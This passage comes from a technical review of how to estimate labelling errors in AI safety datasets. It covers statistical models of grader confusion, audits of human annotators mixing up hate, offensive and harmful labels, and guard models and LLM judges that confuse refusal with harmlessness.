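Neighbour consensus uses two neighbours because one would provide only the first two equations, which have many solutions. The values 0.31 and 0.199 also fit a dataset in which 48% of items are unsafe, annotators miss 36% of them, and nobody flags a safe item. In that dataset, all three labels would be "unsafe" 12.8% of the time instead of 15.4%, so the third label rules it out. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, uses a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal to prove in general that two labels per item are insufficient and three can be enough.

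The same limit applies to the Dawid–Skene model. Two graders and two labels produce three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each grader and the share of unsafe items. With three graders, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fits the model to only two graders, both language models classifying comments in code. It starts the algorithm from 400 human labels and adds small artificial counts to each grader's confusion matrix, with more on the diagonal. This can produce sensible results, but they depend partly on the human labels and the artificial counts, because the language models' labels alone cannot determine the error rates.

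Conflated labels make identification harder. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) defines the *Kruskal rank* of a matrix as the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. For three graders and K labels, Kruskal's theorem guarantees a unique answer if the ranks of the graders' three matrices add up to at least 2K + 2. With the labels hate, harassment and violence, this threshold is 8, and three graders who can tell all three labels apart reach 9. If one of them treats hateful and harassing messages exactly alike, two rows of that grader's matrix are identical and its rank falls to 1. This lowers the total to 7, so the theorem no longer guarantees a unique answer. If all three graders treat hate and harassment exactly alike, their labels contain no information about the difference.

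Datasets with several labels per item offer another source of repetition. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* proves that the error rates for one label can be worked out from that label and two others on the same item. A single annotator's ticks for hate, violence and insult could be enough to estimate the error rates for hate. But this requires the ticks for violence and insult to be independent of each other among hateful messages, and also among non-hateful ones, which seems unlikely for categories that so often occur together.

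Even with enough labels, these patterns don't determine which name belongs to which category. In the example with two neighbours, the equations also hold if 70% of items are unsafe and annotators label 90% of the unsafe items "safe" and 80% of the safe items "unsafe". This is the same solution with the category names swapped. With the 14 categories of BeaverTails, there are about 87 billion ways to assign the names.

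Methods that work without correct labels usually assume that graders are right more often than wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the Dawid–Skene model to the verdicts of language-model judges, then names the model's classes to agree as closely as possible with the majority vote. This needs no correct labels, but it fails if most judges are wrong.

A one-sided confusion can also make it fail to name each hidden category after the label it receives most often. In the absorption table, B labels 65% of hateful messages and 100% of harassing messages "harassment", so both categories would be named "harassment". The analyst can tell them apart by comparing them. Only one ever receives the label "hate", so that one must be hate.

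### Errors that depend on the item

Confident learning and neighbour consensus both assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, so a blatantly hateful message is as likely to be labelled harassment as a subtle one. The absorption table shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose A's labels are correct, so B has mislabelled 130 of 200 hateful messages as harassment. Suppose also that an ideal classifier has learned the exact probability of B giving each label.

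First, suppose B's errors are random. The classifier then gives every hateful message a probability of 0.35 for hate and 0.65 for harassment, and gives every harassing message a probability of 1 for harassment. The thresholds are 0.35 for hate and 0.86 for harassment. The 130 mislabelled messages meet the hate threshold but not the harassment threshold, so confident learning finds them all, even though B mislabelled most of the hateful messages. A real classifier's probabilities would vary around these values, and confident learning would miss some of the errors.

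Now suppose B instead applies a strict cut-off, recording the 70 most blatant messages as hate and the other 130 as harassment. The table is identical, but the classifier can learn B's rule. It gives the blatant messages a probability of 1 for hate and the subtle ones a probability of 1 for harassment. Both thresholds are then 1 and every recorded label meets its threshold, so confident learning finds no errors. Neighbour consensus also finds none if each subtle message's nearest neighbours are other subtle messages, which all have the same wrong label.

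This matters because different cut-offs are a likely cause of one-sided confusion. The estimators work best on errors that look accidental, and a grader who consistently follows the wrong rule can appear to make no errors. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest grouping similar texts and treating the error rates as constant within each group. This helps if, for example, annotators are less careful with long texts. It doesn't help with different cut-offs, because the labels within the group of subtle messages don't vary.

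With several graders, the Dawid–Skene model can detect B's cut-off as long as the other graders' cut-offs differ from B's. If all the graders use the same strict cut-off, the hidden label the model infers will reflect that cut-off.

### Graders who err together

The Dawid–Skene model treats each vote as independent evidence, which is wrong when graders share their mistakes. In the earlier example, A labels an item safe. If five language models, each with B's error rates, label it unsafe and their errors are independent, the probability that the item is unsafe rises to 57%. If the five always give the same verdict, their votes provide only as much evidence as one vote, and the correct probability is 5%. The Dawid–Skene model would still give 57%, even with an accurate confusion matrix for every grader.

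When the confusion matrices must also be estimated from the data, two identical graders are enough to distort the results. Suppose C always copies B. The model can fit two graders who never disagree only by treating both as error-free. It therefore uses B's verdicts as the true labels, and the estimated share of unsafe items rises from 30% to 55%. A, the most accurate of the three graders, then appears to miss 51% of unsafe items.

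Real judges can be close to copies of one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. The judges also shared a particular confusion. Wrongly choosing "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the confusions on these pairs, although only 16.5% of the reference labels were contradictions.

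Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of independent votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same matrices would have reached about 94%. The Dawid–Skene model and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of this gap on the datasets tested.

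The experiment didn't involve safety labels, although a test on preference pairs gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes. The experiment also deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be readings that a sizeable minority would defend. Kohli controlled for difficulty by comparing pairs with similar levels of human disagreement, but difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% when the levels were divided more finely.

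Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms tend to align with each other. Let J_j be 1 if judge j votes "unsafe" and 0 otherwise. For an item with true label y, the probability of a set of votes is

P(J | y) ∝ exp( Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk J_j J_k )

The number h_j describes judge j's own tendency to vote "unsafe" on items with label y. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "unsafe" together, and negative if they tend not to. Setting all the couplings to zero gives the independent model.

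They prove that the independent model can go wrong however large the panel of better-than-chance judges is. For example, the theorem's conditions hold when 30% of judges vote "unsafe" on each safe item, and votes on unsafe items are correlated because the judges share things such as training data. On three-quarters of unsafe items, 90% of judges vote "unsafe", but on the other quarter they fail together and only 10% do. Each judge is right 70% of the time on both kinds of item. When the panel fails together, the independent model treats the large "safe" majority as overwhelming evidence. If 30% of items are unsafe, it gets a quarter of the unsafe items wrong, or 7.5% of all items, and adding judges doesn't help.

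A model that includes the dependence can get these items right. About 30% of a large panel should vote "unsafe" on a safe item, so a share of only 10% is suspiciously low and is a sign of the shared failure.

Balasubramanian and colleagues combined ten judges' verdicts on whether online comments were toxic, without using correct labels. To score the results, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the human annotators had called it toxic. A plain majority vote was right 69.5% of the time and a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent 69.4%, while the Ising model with separate couplings for toxic and non-toxic comments reached 79.2%. The average coupling was 0.44 between Anthropic's models and 0.30 between models from different developers, so mixing developers would reduce the dependence between judges but not remove it.

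They suggest checking for dependence by looking for correlations between graders that remain after accounting for the estimated true label. This check needs more than three graders. With three graders and two labels, the model that assumes independence has as many unknowns as there are frequencies to explain, so it can usually fit them exactly, leaving no correlations to detect. It fits perfectly in the example in which C copies B.

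The Ising model is also limited because it assumes that all dependence comes from pairs of judges. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops even this assumption, on the grounds that language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods, so their errors might be related in any way. Without further information or assumptions, the votes can then only narrow the error rates to a range.

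### What a finite dataset can guarantee

Most proofs about these estimators show that they would find the right matrix given unlimited data or exact probabilities, but do not give the likely error for a dataset of a particular size. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) provide what they believe is the first error guarantee for transition matrices estimated from a finite dataset.

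The method builds on *anchor points*, items that almost certainly have a particular true label. If a message is certainly hate, the probability that it is labeled "harassment" is the rate at which hate is mislabeled as harassment. Earlier methods estimated that probability at a single point, which can require a lot of data. In the worst case, with ten features and a moderately smooth relationship between the features and the labels, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many items.

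De Juan and colleagues avoid this by using a group of items. For each label, they train a selector to accept only the items most likely to carry that label, while still accepting a minimum number. They then count the recorded labels among the accepted items. If the hate selector accepts 1,000 messages and 200 of them are labeled "harassment", the estimated error rate is 20%.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error in any of the rates for a label is no larger than

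C × (R + ε) + √(2 ln(K/δ) / m)

Here m is the number of accepted items in data that the selector did not train on, and K is the number of labels. The second term is the uncertainty from counting, and halving it takes four times as many accepted items. For three labels and 95% confidence, it is 9 percentage points with 1,000 accepted items and 3 points with 10,000.

The first term is a bias. R is the smallest share of wrong items that any selector of this size would accept, and ε measures how far the trained selector falls short of the best one. If the dataset has no nearly pure examples of a label, R stays above zero and more data won't remove it.

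The guarantee is weakest for the most conflated pairs because C is largest for them. For hate, C is 2 divided by the gap between the rate at which graders label hateful messages "hate" and the highest rate at which they give that label to messages in any other category. If they give it to 60% of hateful messages and 15% of harassing ones, C is 4.4, and an R + ε of 2% can add as much as 9 percentage points to the error. If the rates are 60% and 50%, C is 20, and the same 2% can add as much as 40 points. The actual error may be much smaller than this upper limit, but the guarantee in the second case is too loose to be useful.

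The guarantee also assumes that errors depend only on the true label. De Juan and colleagues note that methods with this assumption often work well in practice even when it isn't quite true, but it would fail badly with B's strict cut-off. The hate selector would choose the blatant messages, all of which B recorded as hate, so the estimated rate at which B records hate as harassment would be zero. The true rate is 65%, and a larger dataset with the same cut-off would give the same wrong estimate.

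## Which safety labels do human annotators mix up?

Human annotators have the most trouble telling safe from unsafe, especially when a prompt disguises what the user wants, and telling hate from related labels such as offensive language and harassment. The evidence on safe and unsafe includes estimated error rates and relabelled samples. The evidence on hate is mostly vote counts and agreement rates, which are less useful for showing which label annotators used in place of another.

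### An audit of safe and unsafe labels

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu and colleagues estimated the label error rates in 11 datasets using neighbour consensus, which compares the labels of similar texts. Seven of the datasets come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments that annotators rated for toxicity, insults, threats and four other qualities. The other four contain conversations with AI models. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF come from Peking University, and Harmless and Red-Team come from Anthropic. In Harmless, annotators chose the less harmful of two conversations. Red-Team contains conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, each with a harmfulness score on a five-level scale.

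The method also flags individual labels as probable errors. It checks how well each text's label matches the labels of its neighbours and flags the labels with the least support. On average, it flagged 6.16% of the labels in a dataset, and Zhu and colleagues give the same figure in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024. The estimates for the conversation datasets were:

| Dataset | Safe items labelled unsafe | Unsafe items labelled safe | Credibility | Labels flagged |
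|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 86.6 | 6.96% |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 88.4 | 4.46% |
| Red-Team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 81.9 | 12.36% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.8% | 50.2% | 50.0 | 15.11% |

*Credibility* summarises a transition matrix in one number. It measures how far the matrix is from a perfect one, which has 100% on the diagonal and 0% everywhere else. The formula takes the square root of the summed squared differences, divides it by √(2K), where K is the number of labels, and subtracts the result from 1. For BeaverTails this gives

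1 − √(0.154² + 0.154² + 0.111² + 0.111²) / √4 = 1 − 0.268 / 2 = 0.866

The score doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed unsafe items. If annotators never raised a false alarm but missed 19% of the unsafe items, the dataset would also score 86.6, but a filter trained on it would learn to let harmful text through.

The flagged share is also much smaller than the error rate that the matrix implies. If annotators mislabel 15.4% of safe items and 11.1% of unsafe ones, then between 11.1% and 15.4% of all BeaverTails labels are wrong, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe items. The method flagged about half that many. Zhu and colleagues describe their cleaning as conservative, so the 6.16% average should not be read as an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

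### Errors that no annotator made

In the Anthropic Harmless matrix, harmful and harmless conversations both have a 50.2% chance of the label "harmless", so the label carries no information about the conversation. The annotators were not necessarily guessing. They had compared pairs of conversations, and Zhu and colleagues labelled the preferred conversation in each pair "harmless" and the other "harmful". When both conversations are harmful, one of them still gets the label "harmless".

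Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of conversations without a mistake. Both conversations are harmful in 45 pairs, both are harmless in another 45, and the remaining 10 pairs contain one of each. Of the 100 harmful conversations, the split labels 45 "harmless", and of the 100 harmless ones, it labels 45 "harmful". The matrix therefore shows a 45% error rate in both directions, although every comparison was correct.

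The split probably also made the labels look worse under this method. The two conversations in a pair usually differ only in the last response, so the nearest neighbour of many conversations will be the other one in the pair, which has the opposite label by construction. In the published version, the team also ran the method on whole pairs, and it flagged 5.4% of them. Leaving Anthropic Harmless out of the average lowers the average from 6.16% to 5.3%.

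Red-Team has a similar problem. Its scores apply to whole conversations, but Zhu and colleagues also cut the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the conversation it came from. In one exchange that the method flagged, a user asks for help with a plan and the model asks what kind of help they need. The exchange is harmless by itself, but is labeled "harmful" because the whole conversation was.

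Other flagged labels look more like annotators' own decisions. In a BeaverTails example, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the model replies that this cannot be done legally. The label is "unsafe", perhaps because the annotator judged the whole exchange instead of just the response. A SafeRLHF response that lists insults for French people has the label "safe".

### Testing the audit against people

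In an early version of the paper, in-house annotators checked toxicity labels in Civil Comments by relabelling 1,000 comments that the method had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They found 604 errors, 415 among the flagged comments and 189 among the rest. Zhu and colleagues divide 415 by 604 and conclude that the method detects 68.7% of errors.

That would be correct if half of all comments were flagged. In fact the method flagged 4.82%, so each unflagged comment in the sample represents about 20 times as many comments as each flagged one. Zhu and colleagues do not correct for this, but the correction takes only their published figures:

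| | Share of all comments | Share found wrong | Errors as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.82% | 41.5% | 2.0% |
| Not flagged | 95.18% | 18.9% | 18.0% |

By this calculation, about 20% of all toxicity labels are wrong and the method finds a tenth of the errors. A flagged label is more than twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so the flags are useful for deciding what to review first. They are much less useful for cleaning a dataset, because most errors would remain and most flags are false alarms.

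The calculation assumes that both samples are random draws from their groups and that the in-house annotators were right. Sampling error alone would only move the result to between about 9% and 11%. The second assumption is more doubtful. Civil Comments records the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, and Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if that share was at least 30%. A comment that a quarter of the original annotators found toxic is therefore labelled "non-toxic", and an in-house annotator who rejects this label agrees with that quarter. Some of the errors are probably disagreements about how bad a comment must be to count as toxic.

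Confirmed errors were about equally common in both directions, affecting 1.9% of the non-toxic labels and 2.5% of the toxic ones. Of the 1,000 flagged labels, the method proposed changing 903 from non-toxic to toxic and 97 from toxic to non-toxic. The in-house annotators confirmed 342 changes in the first group (38%) and 73 in the second (75%). The first group has more confirmed errors because 86% of the labels in the dataset are "non-toxic", about six times as many as are "toxic". The larger count is therefore not evidence that the original annotators were especially likely to overlook toxicity.

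The estimated matrix for toxicity does not fit the whole dataset either. According to the matrix, annotators call 29.7% of non-toxic comments and 77.3% of toxic comments "toxic". At least 29.7% of all labels would then be "toxic", but the actual share is 14%. The estimate may come from a sample with a different mix of labels, or the neighbours may often have different true labels.

The human check also undermines the paper's claim that the method saves about 90% of the work of finding missed toxic comments, which assumes that such comments make up 3% of the dataset. Unflagged errors amount to 18% of all comments, but only 14% of comments are labeled toxic. Even if every toxic label were wrong, at least 4% of comments would be toxic ones that both the annotators and the method missed. The method flagged another 1.6%. Reviewers would find missed comments faster without help if there were more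 of them, so the saving would fall to 69% if they made up 10% of the dataset.

### Prompts that disguise what the user wants

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the guard model WildGuard. They wanted prompts whose harmfulness depends on the user's intent, so they trained three classifiers on a tenth of the training data, applied them to the rest, and kept prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. One or more of six students then read each prompt without seeing its original label, described the user's intent in a sentence, and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful".

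The project kept 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. After merging the scale into safe and harmful, Ferrao and colleagues found that 72.5% of the prompts kept their original label, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe.

These percentages describe hard cases and can't be applied to WildGuardMix as a whole. The overall direction is also uncertain, because the split across the 1,275 prompts is about 194 to 157, which gives a McNemar's statistic of 3.9, barely above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

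The direction is clearer for adversarial prompts, which wrap a request in a framing such as a story or role-play and make up 70.1% of the selection. Among these, 18.7% moved from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts. One prompt is a request for a comedy sketch about refugees, framed as part of a study of humour. Its annotator chose "uncertain harmful". Wrapping can also make a harmless request look suspicious. Another prompt casts the model as a sharpshooter in a lawless future, but the request is only for advice on aiming better in a video game. Its annotator chose "completely safe".

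The original labels came from automated labellers, and Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the wrapping hid the intent from these labellers more than from people. If so, the relabelling compares human graders with automated ones, and a changed label is not necessarily a human mistake.

The 27.5% of labels that changed should therefore be compared with how often the students disagreed with each other. On 225 prompts with more than one annotator, their kappa was 0.55 for safe against harmful. If they used the two labels about equally often, two students disagreed on roughly 22% of these prompts, which is not far below the rate of disagreement with the original labels. The paper describes the students' disagreements as mostly between neighbouring points on the scale "rather than across the safe/harmful boundary", but "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbouring points on opposite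 sides of that boundary.

There is some evidence that the students' labels are better than the original ones. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same prompts, once with each set of labels. Average F1 on two other safety datasets was slightly higher with the students' labels, at 0.811 compared with 0.800. However, the study's design makes it hard to examine individual students' labelling habits. The researchers divided the range from 0.35 to 0.65 into six equal bands and gave each student one band, so a student who labels many prompts harmful may be strict or may have received more harmful prompts. Only the prompts that several students labelled can distinguish these explanations.

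### Hate and offensive language

Annotators who agree that a text is objectionable must still decide what kind of harm it contains. The best-known case is distinguishing hate speech from language that is only offensive. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing words from an online list of hate terms. At least three crowdworkers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The researchers told them that hate speech is language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade or insult its members, and warned that an offensive word doesn't by itself make a tweet hateful.

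The crowdsourcing platform reported an agreement score of 92%. The vote counts are less reassuring:

| Label | Majority vote | Unanimous vote | Unanimous share of majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | 26% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% | 70% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | 71% |

The workers were unanimous on 66% of the tweets. If each tweet had exactly three workers, a randomly chosen pair would have agreed at most about 77% of the time, so the platform's score must measure something other than pairwise agreement. Agreement was far lower for hate, with at least one worker dissenting on about three-quarters of the tweets that most workers called hateful.

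The rarity of hate in this dataset could explain only a small part of this result. Because there are so many offensive tweets, occasional mistakes will sometimes give one of them a two-to-one majority for hate. If each worker independently mistook 5% of the offensive tweets for hate, these accidental majorities would make up about 0.6% of the dataset, while the hate labels without unanimous support make up 3.7%. The paper doesn't report which label the dissenting workers chose, but it was most likely offensive, which is the closest in meaning to hate and by far the most common label.

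Davidson and colleagues also read individual tweets and found that the workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but derogatory words for women as only offensive, even though the definition covers any targeted group. For tweets about women, this would cause more hateful tweets to be labeled offensive than offensive tweets to be labeled hateful. A single table for the whole dataset would average these errors with those for other targets. A model trained on the labels could learn that contempt for women is a milder kind of harm.

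Some other errors seem to come from haste. The workers labelled as hate speech a tweet that applied a vulgar word to curiosity, perhaps because they thought curiosity was a person. They gave the same label to a tweet that objected to a sports team's racist name. But they did not apply it to a tweet that called people "subhuman trash" without using a slur. These examples suggest that workers reacted to particular words even though their instructions told them to consider the context.

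The rows of the paper's confusion matrix are the workers' majority labels, and the columns are the predictions of a classifier trained on those labels, so the matrix measures the classifier's errors, not the workers'. The classifier mislabeled almost 40% of the hate speech, mostly by choosing a milder label. This is not the rate at which people confuse hate with offensive language, although the two are related, since a classifier can't learn a boundary that the workers applied inconsistently. The evidence of the workers' own confusion is in their vote counts and in the tweets themselves.

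### Labels with nearly the same meaning

Some pairs of labels are hard to tell apart because their definitions barely differ. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues tested this before labelling a large dataset in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018). They gave crowdworkers five labels for inappropriate tweets: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying. The definition of offensive language included profanity and strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language used to insult a target. Abusive language was "any strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity" that could debase someone or show intense emotion. Most tweets that meet the first definition also meet the second.

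In the first round, five workers labelled each of 300 tweets and could choose several labels. Agreement was high, but most votes were for "normal" or "spam". For the second round, the researchers kept 88 tweets that workers had agreed were inappropriate and usually collected about 20 judgements for each. Workers agreed far less on which labels to give these tweets.

To find the conflated pairs, Founta and colleagues counted the votes that each label received on each tweet and compared the counts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two labels receive votes in the same proportions across all the tweets and 0 when they never receive votes on the same tweet. They also calculated correlations, which show whether tweets with more votes than average for one label also have more than average for the other. The main results from the second round were:

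| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive and abusive | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.002 |
| Abusive and hateful | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Offensive and hateful | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| Offensive and aggressive | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Abusive and aggressive | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Cosine similarity tends to be higher for popular labels, because two labels that both receive many votes will often receive them on the same tweets. For example, "offensive" and "hateful" have a similarity of 0.54 although their correlation is slightly negative. The correlations are more informative. In the second round, "offensive" and "abusive" are the only pair whose correlation is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the 5% threshold to 0.5% because there are ten pairs to test.

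Founta and colleagues merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" into one label. The evidence for including "aggressive" is weaker. Rank correlations clearly linked it to "abusive" in the first round, but in the second round its correlations with the other two labels did not pass the corrected threshold. The researchers then ran a separate trial with each of the three names for the merged label and got similar results, so the workers apparently treated the words as interchangeable. The researchers kept the name "abusive".

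The vote counts don't show whether workers confused the labels or thought that both applied. A tweet gets the same counts if ten workers tick only "offensive" and ten tick only "abusive" (confusion) as it does if ten tick both labels and ten tick neither (co-occurrence). The difference may not matter much when deciding whether to merge the labels, since a distinction that adds little information is a candidate for removal either way. It would matter to anyone who wanted to know whether the workers understood the definitions.

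The researchers dropped the "cyberbullying" label because workers seldom chose it and its definition usually requires repeated behaviour, which nobody can see in a single tweet. They kept "hateful" as a separate label because its votes didn't correlate significantly with those of any other label and its definition names specific grounds for the attack, such as race or religion.

With four labels left (abusive, hateful, normal and spam), at least four of five workers agreed on almost 70% of the original 300 tweets, though Founta and colleagues acknowledge that the task had also become simpler. In the final set of 80,000 tweets, at least four of five workers agreed on 55.9%. Most of these votes were again for normal (59%) or spam (22.5%), so the figure is weak evidence of how well workers separated abusive from hateful tweets. The researchers report that workers still sometimes confused the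 two. Some confusion may also have arisen because the tweets were in English, while 48% of the workers came from Venezuela and fewer than 10% from the United States.

The merged label creates a problem for anyone who combines datasets. Founta and colleagues include offensive tweets under "abusive", while Davidson and colleagues label them separately as "offensive". Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, compared ten datasets and found no consensus on the classes. When they reduced the labels to "hate" and "not hate", they discarded items with ambiguous labels such as "abusive", because these may not be hateful. One of the ten datasets uses the labels "racism" and "sexism", which both become "hate" under this scheme. The workers in Davidson's dataset, however, often labelled sexist tweets as only offensive. A combined dataset would then contain similar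 tweets with opposite labels even if every annotator had followed the instructions.

### Kinds of harm in videos

Annotators confuse kinds of harm in videos as well as in short texts. In *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024) defined six categories: information harms such as conspiracy theories, hate and harassment, addictive harms such as gambling, clickbait, sexual harms, and physical harms. A video could belong to several. They used keywords and lists of problematic channels to collect videos that were likely to be harmful, and had 19,422 of them labelled by two groups. Ten communication students with extensive training on the categories labelled the videos, one student to a video, and 544 crowdworkers labelled the same videos, three to a video.

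By majority vote, the crowdworkers labeled 12,668 videos harmful. For 4,976 of these (39.3%), no two workers chose the same category. Much like the workers in Founta's second round, they agreed that the content was harmful but disagreed about the type of harm.

Part of this figure comes from disagreement about whether a video is harmful at all. When two workers call a video harmful and the third calls it harmless, only the first two choose categories, so a majority requires them to have one in common. However, workers could tick several categories, which made overlap easier. The workers' agreement was only 0.21 by *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two graders.

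The crowdworkers called a video harmful 74.9% of the time when the trained students considered it harmful, and 71.0% of the time when the students considered it harmless. The two rows of the matrix are almost the same, as they were for Anthropic Harmless. These labels were not converted from comparisons, so the similarity means that the crowd's verdicts depended very little on the students' verdicts. Many of the videos were borderline because the collection deliberately searched for harmful material. The crowdworkers also spent little more than a minute on each video on average, and received $2 for 25 videos.

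The students' agreement with one another varied widely by category. Jo and colleagues measured it for each category separately, then gave the students more training and measured it again:

| Category | First measurement | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Sexual | 78.0% | 95.4% |
| Clickbait | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| Physical | 71.8% | 89.7% |
| Information | 71.1% | 91.4% |
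| Hate and harassment | 58.8% | 85.2% |

Hate and harassment was the hardest category at first, with 58.8% agreement. That is weak for trained annotators, since two people who each applied a label to a random half of the videos would agree 50% of the time. Jo and colleagues point out that hate depends on context and that recognizing it often requires combining speech with images, while sexual content is usually visible on the screen.

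Much of the disagreement about hate and harassment seems to have come from students applying different rules. Agreement rose by 26 percentage points in the second measurement, after they had discussed their disagreements. If that measurement used videos they had just discussed, the gain would be smaller on new ones. Clickbait became the hardest category because agreement on it rose by only 4 points. Its definition depends on whether a title is exaggerated, and students may still disagree about how much exaggeration is too much after further training.

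On the simpler question of whether a video was harmful, the students agreed 88% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.37. The large majority of harmful videos, which Jo and colleagues give as the reason, can't fully explain the low kappa. If two annotators each call 81% of videos harmful, as the paper reports, and agree on 88%, their kappa is about 0.61. The published kappa is an average over six groups of annotators, and some groups may have had a more uneven mix of labels or agreed much less than others. Most videos in this study have a single student's label as the reference, so some of the crowd's apparent errors are disagreements that another trained student might also have had.

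## Which safety labels do automated judges and guard models mix up?

Several automated graders mix up the labels "refused" and "harmless". Some guard models have learned to treat refusal language as a sign that a response is harmless, while another automated grader flags responses as unsafe when they refuse a harmful request and then discuss its topic. Audits of judges on issues other than refusal find mostly false alarms in some tasks and mostly missed violations in others.

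### Refusals in guard-model training data

WildGuard labels refusal and harm separately, and the two labels can occur in any combination, since a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content. In August 2026, *When Refusal Looks Safe* reported how often the two labels occur together in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the training data for the guard model GuardReasoner.

| Dataset | Responses to harmful prompts | Refusals | Refusals labelled harmful |
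|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 21,286 | 10,651 | 0 |
| GR-Train | 43,074 | 19,750 | 114 (0.58%) |

The individual labels may all be correct. Developers often produce harmless examples by giving harmful prompts to a safety-trained model, which usually refuses, and harmful examples by giving such prompts to a model without safety training, which usually complies. Few of these responses contain both a refusal and harmful content.

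Some guard models miss harmful content because they learn to label every refusal harmless. This rule is correct for all 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix, which make up half of that dataset's responses to harmful prompts, and it fails on only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train. Because so few examples contradict the rule, training does little to correct a model that relies on it. The rule is also easy to learn, because refusals tend to use similar phrases, while judging the rest of a response requires understanding what it would help someone do.

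An analyst can find the missing combination of refusal and harm labels by counting how often each pair occurs together. An empty cell in the resulting table does not prove that a classifier confuses refusal with harm, but it is a warning that one may. Checking each label separately would not reveal the gap, and neither would a confusion matrix for "harmful" and "harmless" if its test set lacked the same combination.

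A third dataset, Aegis2, has more varied harmless responses. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic ones, many of which offer other help, explain the potential harm or steer the conversation towards a safer topic. Two guard models trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it relied on the shortcut much less. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Some guards with undisclosed training data also relied on the shortcut, and the audit cannot show why.

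### Responses that refuse and then explain

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error while testing a way to make audio-language models, which respond to speech, refuse harmful requests. Their grader came from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. It is a version of the language model Mistral-7B trained to recognise whether a response fulfils a harmful request. Lin and colleagues call it a judge, although this training makes it closer to a guard model. They compared its labels with those of human annotators on 500 responses from five audio models. The annotators did not know which model had produced a response, whether the new method was active, or how the grader had labelled it.

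| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: safe** | 271 (86.3%) | 43 (13.7%) | 314 |
| **Human: unsafe** | 3 (1.6%) | 183 (98.4%) | 186 |
| **Total** | 274 | 226 | 500 |

Agreement is 90.8% and kappa is 0.811, which would pass the usual threshold for reliable labels. But 43 of the 46 disagreements go in the same direction, and McNemar's statistic is 34.8, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

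The 43 false alarms also share a pattern. In each one, the model clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous, how to prevent the harm, or what legal alternatives existed. Lin and colleagues conclude that the grader reacted to the topic rather than to what was said about it. A model that refuses in one sentence would therefore get a better score than one that refuses and explains why.

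They also conclude that the grader overstates how often the models produced harmful responses. This is true in the sample, where the grader called 45.2% of the responses unsafe and the annotators called 37.2% unsafe. They have weaker support for their claim that the errors make the new method look less effective than it is. Checking that claim requires knowing how often the grader raised false alarms with and without the method, and the published matrix combines the two conditions.

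Lin and colleagues measured refusals separately, by searching responses for phrases on a list. This method can also confuse refusal language with actual refusal, because some of the phrases appear in helpful answers too. The human check did not cover these refusal counts.

### Mentioning information and leaking it

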